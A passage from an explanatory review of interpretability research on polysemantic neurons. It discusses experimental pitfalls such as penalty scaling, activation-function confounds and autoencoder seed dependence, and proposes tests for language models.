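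The one-hot autoencoder largely avoids this problem because its feature vectors start with about the same length at any width. But its L1 penalty pushes every weight toward zero at the same rate, whatever its size, and a typical starting weight shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.016 as the layer grows from 256 to 4,096 neurons. A penalty that works well in the narrow layer can therefore set most of the weights in the wide one to zero.

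Researchers can also stop training too early. When some features were much rarer than others, Jermyn and colleagues found that the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off, especially in the widest networks. They suspect the networks were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss. Researchers should therefore train until the number of polysemantic neurons stops changing, or at least report it at several points in training.

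Changing the activation function can have a larger effect than the cause under study. Abedsoltan and colleagues counted a neuron as specialised if its weights closely matched the variables relevant to one cluster. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its activity came from that cluster. Of the active neurons, 15.7% were specialised with ReLU and 77.7% with GELU. About 66% of the specialised ReLU neurons and 46% of the specialised GELU neurons were monosemantic.

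Multiplying these figures gives the share of active neurons that were monosemantic, about 10% for ReLU and 36% for GELU. But the ReLU networks had 3,879 active neurons and the GELU networks only 431, so the ReLU networks had more monosemantic neurons in total, about 400 compared with about 150. Researchers should report both the share and the count, because they lead to opposite conclusions.

### An ablation that changed two things

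A small set of experiments, published online by an independent researcher without peer review, shows how easily these problems can affect a conclusion. The networks had eight features and three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, so they had room for every feature. The experiments varied the weight penalty, initialisation, noise and activation function, with ten runs per setting.

The headline result was that replacing an L1 penalty with an L2 penalty reduced interference by 17.9%. However, the L1 networks in this comparison used ReLU and the L2 networks used GELU. These are some of the settings:

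| Initial weights | Noise | Penalty | Activation | Interference | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Uniform | L1 | ReLU | 8.70 | 0.0122 |
| Random | Uniform | L2 | GELU | 7.14 | 0.0024 |
| Random | Heavy-tailed | L1 | ReLU | 9.11 | 0.0133 |
| Random | Heavy-tailed | L2 | ReLU | 8.35 | 0.0032 |
| Orthogonal | Uniform | L1 | ReLU | 8.11 | 0.0044 |

The first two rows are the main comparison. The next two differ only in the type of penalty, and the reduction between them is 8.3%, less than half that between the first two. If these runs varied as much as those in the first row (standard deviation 1.45), this difference is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that L2 penalties reduce mixing, although they might.

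The L1 networks also had about four to five times the training error. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each penalty until the errors matched. The experiment doesn't directly test the theory of Lecomte and colleagues because it penalised weights, while their L1 penalty applied to activations.

Another weakness is that the interference score came from a sparse autoencoder with 16 directions for a 12-dimensional layer. That many directions have to overlap even if the network's eight features don't. Random directions in 12 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.24, and the averages in these experiments ranged from 0.25 to 0.31. Since the features were known, it would have been simpler to turn them on one at a time and record which neurons responded.

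### Applying the tests to language models

The width sweep is the hardest test to apply to a language model because it requires knowing how many features there are, and a partial list is not enough. If each feature ends up on one randomly chosen neuron out of m, two given features share a neuron with probability 1/m, whether the model has half as many features as neurons or ten times as many. Checking 1,000 known features would therefore give about the same number of shared pairs in an uncrowded model as in a very crowded one.

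Tests that intervene in training need less information. Researchers could train several small language models from the same initial weights, with the examples in a different order, and check whether the features on a fixed list form the same pairs each time. They could also add features to the training data, such as invented words, and control how often each one appears, how often two appear together, and what follows them. If the same word always follows two invented words, distinguishing them would do little to improve the model's predictions, and they might share neurons. If different words follow, the model has to distinguish them to predict the next word well. This would be a version of the label test inside a language model.

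Invented words would also avoid the problem that Ait Hou and Hwa identified, because each could have one spelling and one meaning. Researchers still wouldn't know how many other features compete for the same neurons, so the experiment could show what affects sharing but not whether the layer is crowded.

To demonstrate crowding directly, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues define a measure for this, the number of features per dimension that a single decoder can recover to a given accuracy. A value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it could represent at right angles. But other causes could still contribute to the mixing.

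Sparse autoencoders can supply candidate features, but the features they find depend partly on the random seed used in training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the other autoencoder. This fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768. If researchers trained one large autoencoder for each of two language models, nearly half the features might fail to match even if the models were identical. Training several autoencoders for each model would show how much of the difference comes from the autoencoders.

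Automatic scores for polysemanticity need similar checks. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* derived conditions that any valid score should meet and tested existing scores on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma. No widely used score clearly passed. Scores based on a language model's descriptions of the features did worse than much simpler ones, despite being among the most compute-intensive. Before using a score to compare causes, researchers could test it on toy networks in which they know which features share a neuron.
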